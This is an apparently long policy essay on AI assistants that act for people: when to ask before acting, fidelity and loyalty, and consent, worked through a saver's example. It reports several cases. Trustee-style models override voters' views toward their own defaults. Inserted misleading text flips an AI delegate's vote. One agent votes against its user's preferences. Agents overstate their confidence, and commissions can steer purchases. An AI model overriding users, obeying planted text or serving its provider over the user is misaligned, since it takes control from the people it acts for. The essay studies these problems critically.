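Suppose a wrong transfer would cost Ana €100, and being asked a question is as bad for her as losing €20. If the assistant's probability that the transfer is right is 0.73, the expected loss from acting is €27, so it asks. At 0.88 the expected loss is €12, so it acts. The threshold for acting is p = 1 − c/L, where c is the €20 for a question and L is the €100 loss, which gives 0.8. If the possible loss were €1,000, the assistant would have to keep asking until its probability reached 0.98.

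Using the same confidence threshold for every task therefore works badly. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared several rules on tasks such as guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness and choosing a flight. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The best confidence threshold changed with the task and the burden assigned to asking. A rule that weighed each question's expected benefit against that burden matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

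Their rule drops the assumption that an answer removes all uncertainty, which makes a large difference in Ana's case. A second question exactly like the first would reduce her expected loss only from about €27 to €23, because her answer might still mislead the assistant. That reduction is too small to justify a question that costs €20. The assistant should look for a more informative question, such as asking when she will need the money. If it can't find one, it may be best to leave her savings where they are.

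An assistant can also let users correct its actions afterward instead of asking first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks less when users can easily make such corrections. Ana's assistant could reasonably ask less before a transfer that her bank can reverse than before an irreversible vote. In simulated cooking tasks, the agent satisfied 56% to 59% of users' unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when given more reasoning effort, apparently because they used it to compose a better answer. Simulated users answered all the questions in these tests, and real users may give vaguer answers.

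The rule does not specify who chooses L and c. If the provider decides that a question costs Ana €30 instead of €20, the assistant will act at 0.73 without asking again. A provider that wants its product to feel effortless has a reason to choose the higher figure.

### When the second answer adds nothing

Suppose the assistant asked Ana both times whether she wanted to "keep her savings safe", and the word "safe" led her to give the same answer each time. After her first answer, the second was certain whether she was cautious or growth-seeking, so it adds no information and the correct probability is still 0.73. The assistant treats the answers as independent, calculates 0.88 and stops asking. It estimates the expected loss at €12, but the correct figure is €27, so by its own rule it should have asked again.

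Most repeated answers fall somewhere between a fresh piece of evidence and a copy. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for this. If the errors in k answers have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), together they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent answers. The formula is exact for errors that follow a bell curve, so it is only a rough guide to Ana's two replies.

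| Correlation between her two answers | Worth in independent answers | Probability that she is cautious | Expected loss from acting | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | €12 | Act |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.79 | €21 | Ask |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | €27 | Ask |

Even a moderate correlation is enough to change the decision, and asking "are you sure?" immediately is likely to produce a very high correlation. In their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues showed people a pop-up that named the patient about to receive the kidney and let them go back. For any of the repeated pairs, people changed their minds at that point in fewer than 2% of cases, far less often than their answers to the contested pairs changed between askings. The pop-up caught accidental selections but very little of this instability.

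Telling a system to count repeated evidence only once can improve its estimates, but it can also make the system discard good evidence. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four current models, which had to combine six reports from two sources. When the reports from each source were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and their estimates got worse because they ignored useful reports. Claude Haiku 5.5 also lost accuracy in that case, but gained when the reports were pure copies. The researchers had told the models how closely the reports were related. Nobody can tell Ana's assistant how much the wording of the question affected her second answer, so it has to find out by asking in a different way.

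### Certainty and thought

Varied questions would give the assistant a better estimate of what Ana will say, but not of how much thought she has given it. A saver who has never considered inflation might answer "low risk" by reflex to five differently worded questions. If the assistant treats those answers as independent, it will put the probability that he is cautious above 0.99. Another saver, who has read about both funds and is torn, might say "low" once and "high" once, which would put her probability at 0.43. The assistant would move the first saver's money at once and keep questioning the second, though the second saver is much closer to a reasoned judgement.

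The probability describes what the system knows about the person, and a person can be very predictable without having thought about the choice at all. Predictability is a poor substitute for thought when Ana's pension is at stake, though it may be enough for a choice between two brands of soap.

Answering an assistant's questions can make people less careful when they review its recommendations. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before making a recommendation. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement stated in the task, for example by offering installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for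 the others, and spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds. They were also more likely to accept a faulty recommendation when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about.

Some of this may be reasonable, since the recommendations suited their tastes better and they also accepted more of the correct ones. But they became more satisfied and checked less, and the ask-or-act rule accounts for neither change. If Ana's assistant interviews her at length and then shows her a transfer to approve, the interview may make her less likely to notice a mistake.

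### What a regulator could require

A regulator could start by requiring providers to record, for each inference that led to an action, the exact question, the answer, the alternatives considered and the probability before and after. An investigator could then see that both of Ana's answers came from the same wording and recalculate the 0.88. This is feasible, since GUIDE already keeps a permanent log of responses and its probabilities. The probabilities would need testing against results, because *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate. A provider should have to show that when its system is 80% sure what users want, it is right about 80% of the time.

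Rewording the question would address the copied answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers collecting human ratings to train AI repeat questions across sessions, reword them and randomise their order. In one set of ratings, removing the least consistent people reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The assistant could use the same checks with Ana. It might describe a risk as a chance of loss today and as a chance of keeping her money next week, and accept "I don't know" as an answer. It would ignore minor purchases and save these checks for high-stakes decisions, because every extra question takes time and collects more personal information.

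Ghafouri and colleagues point out that rewording a question may not expose a misunderstanding, because a person can answer consistently while meaning something different from what the questioner meant. If Ana takes "safe" to mean that the state insures her deposit, she may say "safe" in every session and still be appalled by a bond fund that loses 5%. Showing her what could happen to her balance would reveal the misunderstanding sooner than another question about safety.

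The regulator could also make providers state their threshold for asking for each type of action, along with the losses and costs used to set it. Auditors could then compare the threshold with the log, and a provider could no longer raise the cost it assigns to a question from €20 to €30 unnoticed. The regulator might set its own minimum threshold for irreversible actions, and some decisions may need a person however sure the system is. But a threshold gives little protection unless the wording of the questions varies, because an assistant could pass a threshold of 0.98 by asking Ana the same question four times.

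## Whether the system chooses as the person would, and whose interests it serves

After Ana's assistant finishes asking her questions, it moves her money into a new fund. She will want to know whether she would have made the same choice. She may also wonder whether the assistant acted in her interest or because its provider earns a fee from the fund.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely the results of a system's choices match the results the person would have brought about by choosing for herself. The definition follows *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI agents that take people's places in group decisions. The paper argues that copying a person's words is the wrong test of a representative. An exact copy is unnecessary, because an agent can word an objection differently without changing the decision.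 Even a near copy may not lead to the same decision, because small differences can grow over several rounds of discussion.

Jarrett and colleagues compare outcomes instead. Let π* be the way the real participants behave, π̃ the way the group behaves once agents have replaced some or all of them, and τ the procedure that turns their contributions into an outcome ω. A function Q gives each participant's payoff from that outcome. The gap between the agents and the people is

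max over τ and Q of L(E[Q(ω)] under π*, E[Q(ω)] under π̃),

where E is an expected value and L measures how far apart the two sets of payoffs are. Good representatives keep the gap near zero. Because the formula takes a maximum, they have to do so under the least favourable procedure considered, and a good average isn't enough.

Suppose an agent votes Ana's shares at random in a company with a million other voters. The result will almost always be the same as if she had voted herself, so a test that compares only the results of that company's votes would pass the agent. The same test could reveal the random voting in a committee of three, where one vote often decides the result.

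Jarrett and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their experiment. They used records of 2,290 people in the UK who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write the criticism in a person's place. When a model replaced only one person, training made little difference to how close an AI judge rated the revised statements to the original, probably because the mediator ignored unusual criticisms. When models replaced the whole group, the larger trained model did clearly better.

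Trained models also left participants' estimated payoffs almost unchanged. But another AI model made those estimates, and Jarrett and colleagues accept that people's own endorsement is the strongest basis for judging fidelity. They built their representatives for simulations and don't propose them as substitutes for accountable people.

When Ana makes a decision alone, the standard is whether she ends up with the fund she would have picked herself. Her pick depends on whether she spends ten minutes on it or a weekend reading, and most tests use the quick choice. Her inconsistency also limits how often an assistant can match her. If she would choose the steady fund on four days out of five, an assistant that always chooses it will match her 80% of the time, and no assistant can do better on average without knowing which days are the exceptions.

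Fidelity is different from satisfaction, though the two are easy to confuse. Ana may be pleased with a fund she would not have picked, or angry when a fund she would have picked falls in price. Fidelity also differs from accurate prediction, because an assistant could predict her choice perfectly and then buy something else. It could also be right about 95 small purchases out of 100 and wrong about her pension.

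Loyalty concerns whose interests the system serves. An assistant that misunderstands Ana can still be loyal to her, and one that takes a commission may happen to buy what she wanted. *Work Agents* (2026) separates fidelity from professional competence, the quality of the work. If Ana haggles badly, an assistant that copies her faithfully will too, and people often want a system that is faithful to their aims but better than they are at carrying them out.

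### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued about whether a representative should be a delegate, who follows voters' stated wishes, or a trustee, who acts on his or her own view of voters' interests. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774, telling the voters of Bristol that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment".

Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles in four language models. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters, then asked the models to vote for them on policies. As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored how well a yes and a no would each serve that voter in six successive five-year periods. One version combined the scores as

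U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + … + δ⁵u₅,

and voted for the option with the higher U. Here u₀ to u₅ are the six scores, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts.

When the future counted heavily, trustees moved towards expert opinion where experts largely agree, such as on limiting carbon emissions, and towards the model's own default position on contested matters. GPT-4o supported more immigration on behalf of 66% of the voters when acting as a delegate and 98% when acting as a trustee. Its support for universal healthcare rose from 65% to 100%. Republican and low-income voters accounted for much of the change.

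The agreement with experts is weaker evidence for trustees than it looks, because every model's default answer on those policies already matched the experts' position. The trustees may have been following the evidence or simply reverting to the model's default. And because the voters were invented, nobody can check whether the delegates predicted them correctly or the trustees served them well. The experiment does show that asking a model to consider someone's long-term interest can make it give less weight to who that person is.

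The choice between the roles is hard in the case of Ana's savings. Suppose she won't need the money for 30 years, and she tells the assistant to keep €10,000 in a deposit account because she wants it safe. The account pays 2% a year and prices rise by 3%, so she would end up with about €7,500 in today's money. A share fund that returned an average of 5% a year would leave her with about €17,800, but it would fall in some years and the return isn't guaranteed.

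An assistant acting as a delegate would leave Ana's money in the account, while one acting as a trustee would buy the fund. The trustee has a good case, since Ana asked for "safe growth" and the account will give her neither. But it may not know that she lies awake when prices fall, or that she expects to lose her job. If she has overlooked inflation, the assistant can correct that factual mistake by showing her the two projected balances. If she still prefers the account, she is judging how much risk is worth taking, and the assistant should follow her judgement.

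Ana may still lose €10,000 after a warning, because people can click through warnings without taking them in. That risk would justify a more insistent conversation, or an offer to move a small part of the money first, but not a secret purchase. This is particularly so because Fulay and colleagues' results suggest that the assistant may be applying the same view of what is good for people to everyone, including Ana.

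### How well agents match particular people

Researchers have tested fidelity mostly with digital twins, which are language models given information about a real person and asked to answer as that person would. In an early study, Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and built an agent from each interview. The agents matched the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

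*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, using digital twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. Both the people and their twins completed 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. Models given only basic facts such as age, sex, income and party scored 0.746, models given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins did better at telling people apart, but the average correlation between a twin's answers and its human's was only about 0.20.

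A twin can score well on accuracy by guessing what most people would say. If most savers rate their appetite for risk between 50 and 70 out of 100, an assistant that guesses 60 for everyone will be within 10 points for most of them without having learned anything about Ana. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) checked for this in four public datasets in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, and in all four, giving everyone the average human answer beat the language model.

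Ahn and colleagues looked at how far each person departed from the average. In one dataset, people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in these departures was stable, so the models were missing real differences between people. Most of this stable variation was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The models recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

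More background information helped only a little. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1, and training models on people's answers made them worse at distinguishing individuals. Stronger models released since then may do better. For now, the results suggest that Ana's assistant should ask her about the decision at hand instead of inferring her choice from her personality and shopping history. *HABERMOLT* (2026), by Low, Duys and colleagues, also supports asking. It reports that agents relying on memory gave more uniform opinions than agents that had interviewed their users on the topic.

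In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, the political scientist Andy Hall tested an AI on voting rather than on answering surveys. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 an account of his views on how companies should be run, then tested it on a proposal by Microsoft shareholders that the company report on whether its AI could put human rights at risk. Hall chose this proposal because reasonable people disagree about it. The delegate recommended voting no, for Hall's own reasons. But it took him only about ten minutes to find misleading text that, when added to the proposal, made the delegate recommend voting yes.

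This delegate would have earned a perfect score on a test that used only honest proposals. But once many shareholders use such agents, people who write proposals will have a reason to word them to sway the agents. Hall now treats AI as one adviser among several and won't let his delegate vote unsupervised. He also suggests warning users when a small change of wording would reverse a recommendation, which a provider could check automatically before each vote.

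*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes how Hall later repeated the exercise with 30 Stanford students. The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing why. A week later, they trained agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and the agents voted on the same proposals. The agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. The class's majority vote would be a fairer baseline, and Ahn and colleagues' results suggest it may be hard to beat.

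Two agents matched all ten of their students' votes. If every agent had a 62% chance of matching on each proposal, a class of 30 would produce two or more perfect scores only about one time in forty, so these two students may have found better methods. One student had asked Claude for the questions it expected her to find hardest, and the other had told it to argue with him. In a later exercise where the agents could trade votes, one agent voted against all its student's preferences and gave no clear reason.

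### Project Deal

Agents have also handled real belongings. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees in December 2025, each for less than ten minutes, about what they would sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each agent then received a $100 budget and instructions based on the interview, and traded in a marketplace on Slack, the company's messaging system, where no human could approve a deal or intervene.

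Anthropic ran the market four times at once. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted, and employees didn't learn which until they completed a survey. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterward to exchange the items.

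When Opus, the stronger model, sold an item in one of the two mixed runs and Haiku sold the same item in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic also used all four runs to estimate the effect on sellers and buyers separately. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equal.

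| What Anthropic measured | People with Opus, compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed | 2.07 more per person | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |
| Ranking of everything bought and sold in a run | 17 of 28 people preferred their Opus run | 0.345 |

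These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Yet people gave deals by both models almost the same fairness rating, 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, where 4 means fair to both sides. The model, which the employees didn't choose, mattered more than their instructions. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference to its results.

Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. Of the 28 people who had each model once, more preferred the Opus run, and a real preference could easily go undetected in a group that small. They may also have cared more about getting the right books than about saving $3. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, so other people might be harder to please. On the other hand, they could compare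 the results of all four runs, while a customer in an ordinary market sees only one.

Project Deal measured competence more than fidelity, because nobody recorded what the employees would have agreed to if they had haggled themselves. One purchase does show that an agent can predict a person's taste exactly and still fall short on both. The agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, which he would probably never have done himself.

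### Trusting an agent one helped to make

Helping to design an agent may not make a person better at spotting its mistakes. In Fell's study of household energy, nearly all of the 12 participants trusted their agents, even though the agents' choices matched their own only some of the time.

The agents' answers differed from the participants' in consistent ways. Participants sometimes chose "neither" when asked to support or oppose a scheme, but the agents never did. People's numerical answers varied widely, while the agents' clustered near the middle of the scale. One question proposed slowing electric car charging when renewable generation was low, and whenever an agent and its human took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour. People gave concrete reasons, such as a sick child who needed warmth, while agents tended to cite principles such as transparency.

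Agents did best on questions where participants agreed with one another. On those questions, an agent could be right without using any information about the person it represented, much like the twins that predicted the average. Participants could not see this, because each saw only one agent.

Fell calls the design process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several causes. When an agent gave a poor answer in the interview, the participant corrected it and ran the test again, so most participants ended with a successful test. People tend to accept vague, flattering descriptions as personal, and to value things they helped to make. Some also preferred the agent's more public-spirited answer to their own. With 12 participants and one underlying model, the study can't show how common these effects are, but it does explain how someone could sincerely vouch for an agent that often misrepresents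 them.

### When people can't see the problem

Much of consumer protection relies on dissatisfied people complaining, switching to a competitor or suing. If Ana can't tell that her assistant represents her badly, she will do none of these things, and its provider will have little reason to improve it. She also won't correct a preference model that looks right to her. People who can afford stronger agents may then gain a little at her expense in every negotiation.

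Errors that look harmless individually can also add up. If an electricity company asked a million household agents about slower car charging, and the agents were biased in the same direction as Fell's, the company would find support that its customers had never given.

Better evidence would come from decisions that the person makes before seeing what the agent would do. *Work Agents* recommends testing twins on such cases. Ana's assistant could occasionally ask her to choose before it reveals its own choice, then compare the two and check whether it did better than a guess based on other savers. Ana would learn little from 20 cases, because if the assistant matched her in 16 of them, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 60% to 95%. But a provider that collected 20 cases from each of 1,000 users could estimate the average match rate to within about a percentage point and see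 which kinds of people it served worst.

This makes the provider, or an auditor with access to its records, the natural choice to do the testing. Fell suggests allowing agents to act only in areas where they have shown good agreement. An assistant might then be allowed to vote Ana's shares on executive pay but have to ask her about climate proposals. Answering the blind questions would take some of the time she hoped to save, so it makes sense to keep them for decisions that matter.

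### A duty of loyalty

Testing whether a system chooses as the person would may not reveal a conflict of interest. Suppose Ana has no view on which of two nearly identical funds to buy. One charges €40 a year on her savings. The other charges €140 and pays €60 of that to the provider of her AI assistant. Ana would have been content with either, so if the assistant buys the more expensive fund, that hardly counts as a failure of fidelity, but it costs her an extra €100 a year for no benefit.

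The law forbids lawyers and trustees to treat people this way, because they are fiduciaries, who must put someone else's interests before their own. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose a similar duty for the companies behind AI agents, modeled on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Agency law treats software as a tool, and courts are unlikely to extend the duty to the companies that build and deploy it. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want Congress to impose the duty by statute, starting with fields such as finance and healthcare.

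The duty would require companies to disclose business relationships that could influence an agent, including referral fees and shared revenue. They couldn't let the agent steer users towards the companies' own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They could use the data it gathers only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use. They would also need the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions.

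Ana's provider would have to tell her about the €60, and telling her wouldn't excuse buying the more expensive fund. If the two funds cost the same and only one paid a commission, the proposal appears to allow buying the one that paid, as long as the commission is disclosed. A stricter rule would ban commissions or require the provider to pass them on to Ana. It would be easier to enforce, because nobody would have to decide when steering becomes material.

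Paid placement, where a seller pays for a prominent position, raises a similar problem. A shopper on a web page can scroll past an advertisement, but a shopper whose agent reads the page and buys something may never learn what else was on it. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which can recommend and buy products. Users don't learn how it weighs Amazon's products against others. The example shows that Amazon has an incentive to steer users, but not that it has done so.

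An auditor could test whether a commission steers an agent by giving it the same requests from the same imaginary savers twice, once with a commission on the more expensive fund and once without. If the agent bought that fund for 31% of savers without the commission and 44% with it, the commission would have moved another 13% of savers into the fund. The auditor would need the provider's cooperation, because the commission might influence the agent through its instructions or its training, and an outsider can't remove that influence from either. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman) sets out a procedure for designing and auditing such systems. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) offers a dataset and methods for testing agents' loyalty from conduct that an outsider can observe.

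American law doesn't yet require any of this. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would ban agents from benefiting their providers to the user's detriment and set up a register of trusted providers, but it was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

Some people would prefer to require only disclosure, which is cheaper and leaves the choice to the customer. Disclosure works when the customer can see the alternatives and has time to compare them. Ana hired an assistant so that she wouldn't have to compare them herself, and she can't judge a commission unless she knows what the assistant would have bought without one.

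Cost is a more serious objection. Commissions can pay for agents that are free to use, and without commissions some people might have only a weaker agent or none. Project Deal suggests that people do worse with weaker agents. A loyalty rule wouldn't prevent this, because a company can sell a weaker agent without being disloyal. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* project distinguishes loyalty from the duty of care, which requires reasonable efforts to avoid foreseeable harm. Any minimum standard of competence would have to come from the duty of care.

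Enforcement would also be difficult. Ana is unlikely to discover that she has lost €100, and even less likely to sue. Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough and want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency. But steering that goes unnoticed won't be reported, so enforcement would have to rely mostly on the paired tests.

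The hardest objection is that a duty of loyalty could let a company overrule the user. Genasci Smith and colleagues would have companies act in users' "best interests", which resembles a trustee's duty. Under that wording, a provider could move Ana's €10,000 into shares against her instructions and claim that it was being loyal. The proposal limits the duty to the task the user delegated, which helps if she gave clear instructions. A statute could remove more of the doubt by specifying that the duty forbids a company from putting its own interests ahead of the user's but never entitles it to overrule her.

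## Consent: what the person has agreed to

An assistant's right to touch Ana's savings depends first on what she agreed to, even if the assistant predicts her choice correctly and takes no commission. The most developed thinking on consent comes from medicine, because doctors and researchers have long had to ask people's permission for things that most people understand poorly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as a transaction in which one person lets another do something to her "under a certain description". Without it, a substantial intrusion into an adult's body or private sphere is usually wrong, even if it would help her and even if she agreed several times before changing her mind. Consent is normally valid only if the person has the relevant information, understands it, has the mental capacity to decide, chooses freely, and expresses agreement.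 Ana's interview meets some of these conditions much better than others.

Courts have used different standards for how much information a doctor must give. Under one, the doctor must disclose what professionals conventionally mention. Under another, it is what a reasonable patient would want to know, and under a third, what this particular patient would want to know given her own aims. The first is hard to apply to AI assistants, which are too new to have settled conventions. Under the second, a reasonable saver would want to know that her answers could move her money and what fees or losses might follow, and nobody told Ana either of these things. The third is hard for a busy doctor to meet, but it should suit a system that has just spent ten minutes asking Ana about her aims. If she mentioned buying a house in the spring, the system could warn her about any fund that ties up her money until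 summer.

People don't always take in the information they are given. Participants in medical trials often overlook the chance that they will get a placebo and overestimate how much the trial will help them. Ana could similarly mistake the interview for a routine set-up questionnaire. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that consent is valid only if the person understands what she is authorising. The assistant could ask Ana to describe in her own words what will happen next, which would test her understanding far better than a ticked box.

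She did answer freely, although her answers would have been less free if the questions had been manipulative or if an employer had paid pensions only through the assistant. Her capacity to consent isn't in doubt either. But if an assistant interviews millions of people, some of them will have early dementia, and a person can talk fluently about her wishes without being able to weigh the consequences.

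The act of agreement is the part of consent that the interview meets least well. In medicine, that act can be anything from signing a form to not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe. Silence counts as agreement with the nurse because everyone knows the convention, but no convention makes answering a question about risk count as permission to move money. Ana did connect her accounts, but that doesn't by itself show she agreed to transfers, because people also connect accounts to budgeting apps that only read the balances.

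### Whether the answer was already a yes

The assistant's provider might argue that Ana had already consented. Consent exists to give people control over what happens to their bodies and property, and Ana exercised that control when she said what she wanted. Asking again would only make her repeat herself. Some philosophers define consent as a state of mind, and on that view a sincere answer looks like good evidence of consent.

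Wanting a result is different from permitting someone to bring it about. A patient who tells her doctor that she wants her knee to stop hurting hasn't agreed to a knee replacement, and she may prefer the pain to the surgery. People also permit things they don't want, such as root canal treatment. The bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress list deciding in favour of a plan and authorising it as separate elements of consent. Another encyclopedia entry, *Informed Consent*, reproduces their list.

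Giving Ana "safe growth" could mean selling her present fund and owing tax on the gain, paying a €150 exit charge, or locking up her savings for three years, and she has said nothing about any of these. Consent also depends on how a choice is described, so agreeing to "a safer fund" isn't agreeing to "a three-year lock-in", even if both phrases describe the same fund.

Bromwich and Millum (2013) open their paper on consent with a notorious case from 1963, in which three researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected patients with live cancer cells. The researchers believed the cells were harmless. They told patients that the injection would test their resistance to disease but didn't mention cancer. A patient might well have wanted to know how good her resistance was, but she hadn't agreed to have it tested with cancer cells.

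Yet people often agree to things nobody has spelled out for them. Someone who gives a friend €200 to organise a birthday dinner doesn't approve the menu, and many investors let a manager trade for them without asking about each trade. Bromwich and Millum's account supports this practice, since it implies that consent can be valid even when the person hasn't understood everything the other party ought to disclose. Ana can therefore consent to someone buying bonds for her without understanding how they are priced.

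This is a good defence of broad delegation, but it works only if the person knows she is handing over a decision and has a fair idea of what might happen and how bad it could be. The host of the dinner knows she has entrusted €200 to someone else, but Ana thought she was describing herself. Jason Yeh had delegated the search for a restaurant table, but not the booking.

The assistant could have closed most of the gap by asking one more question at the end of the interview: "May I move up to €2,000 a month between your funds without checking with you, as long as there is no exit charge?" If Ana had said yes, she would have given broad consent, which the assistant could have recorded as a mandate, meaning a grant of authority with a stated purpose, limits and an end date.

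Refusing requires much less than consenting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a "no" to an intervention in the body often stands even when the person lacks the information that a valid "yes" would require. The same rule makes sense for savings. If Ana tells the assistant to leave her pension alone because she has misunderstood the tax rules, it can explain the rules to her, but it can't change the pension against her instruction.

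### Specific, broad and renewed consent

Medical researchers have experience with three kinds of consent. Specific consent works like an approval, broad consent works like standing authority, and renewed consent gives people regular chances to reconsider as circumstances change.

Clinical trials use specific consent. Researchers explain the trial's purpose, methods, risks, benefits and alternatives before participants sign. But a form that lists every serious risk can become so long that people understand less of it. A long form still has some value as a record of what the researchers disclosed, but Ana would gain little from a prospectus before each transfer.

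Broad consent is common in biobanks, which store samples and health data for later research. UK Biobank recruited about half a million volunteers for studies that nobody could have listed at the time. Volunteers get oversight instead of details about each study, with the biobank deciding which researchers may use the data and for what.

From 1990, members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University, believing that it was for a study of diabetes. The consent form used broader language, and researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral migrations. The migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to settle the dispute and returned the samples. People judge what they have agreed to mainly from the conversation, even when the form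 is broader. An assistant's provider should expect Ana to do the same if it interviews her about safety and then relies on a clause in its terms of service to vote her shares.

Renewed consent, which researchers often call dynamic consent, lets participants see new uses of their data and change their choices over time. It suits long studies, where a child whose parents enrolled her can decide for herself once she grows up. But it depends on people coming back, which Low and Duys found hard to achieve on Habermolt. Frequent requests can also lead people to say yes automatically.

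Someone also has to decide how the assistant should treat silence. If Ana ignores a yearly reminder and her permission lapses, her savings stay where they are, which does her little harm. But if the assistant pays her rent, a lapse could leave her homeless. It would make more sense to choose the rule for each task, based on whether wrongly stopping or wrongly continuing would do less damage.

Ana would probably do best to give broad consent to small transfers that her bank can reverse and specific consent to each vote. The assistant would ask her to renew her permission whenever it gained a new ability or was about to buy a new kind of product, since renewal on a fixed date could come too late for either.

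### What people told Meta's forum

When people discuss AI agents at length, they tend to favour something close to renewed consent. In October 2024, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab assembled 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey for separate deliberations in each country, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) adds that another 1,033 people answered the same two surveys without deliberating, so the lab could separate the effect of the discussion from other changes in opinion.

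Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports on a deliberation in which participants considered 19 proposals, alternating between small groups and sessions with experts. They supported agents that remember past conversations, as long as users know about it and can control it. They preferred making active choices about memory to having it on by default or being asked only once. They also wanted reminders that an agent could personalise its behaviour, and they liked agents that ask clarifying questions first. They were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks on their own without making clear what they are doing. Even so, fewer people agreed after deliberating that more proactive agents are intrusive.

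A second forum in November 2025 came closer to Ana's situation. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India were cautious about letting agents handle high-stakes medical or financial tasks, but became more open if the agent offered safeguards, such as having to get approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants also preferred agents to ask about a user's culture rather than infer it from location or language.

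Companies that build agents took part in both forums, but they have a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, so they had little to gain from this result. It is also easy to favour more control in a discussion, where exercising it takes no effort. In practice, the same people might tap through the active choices they asked for.

### Taking consent back

People who join a medical study can leave it at any point. One reason is that a researcher who could hold them to their original consent would have arbitrary control over them. Ana needs the same right with her assistant. But withdrawing consent only prevents actions the assistant hasn't yet taken, and her chances of undoing the others vary a great deal.

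If the assistant moved money between Ana's own accounts, she can usually move it back, though she may lose money if prices have changed. If it sent an instant euro payment to someone else, the money arrived within about ten seconds, and she may need the recipient's cooperation to get it back. Some messaging apps can delete a message from the other person's phone, but that doesn't help if they have already read it. If the message accepted an offer, Ana may have a contract that she can't cancel by switching off the assistant.

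The preference model causes a different problem, because it can exist in several places. If Ana deletes the notes, a copy may remain in a backup or with a retailer that received her profile. The conversation may also have helped to train another model. Meta tells users on a help page that they can delete details Meta AI has saved about them at any time, and that the company uses their interactions to improve its AI. Deleting a saved detail doesn't by itself undo that use. The dependable way to remove one person's influence from a trained model is to train it again without her data, which is expensive. Cheaper methods exist, but it is hard to verify that they have worked.

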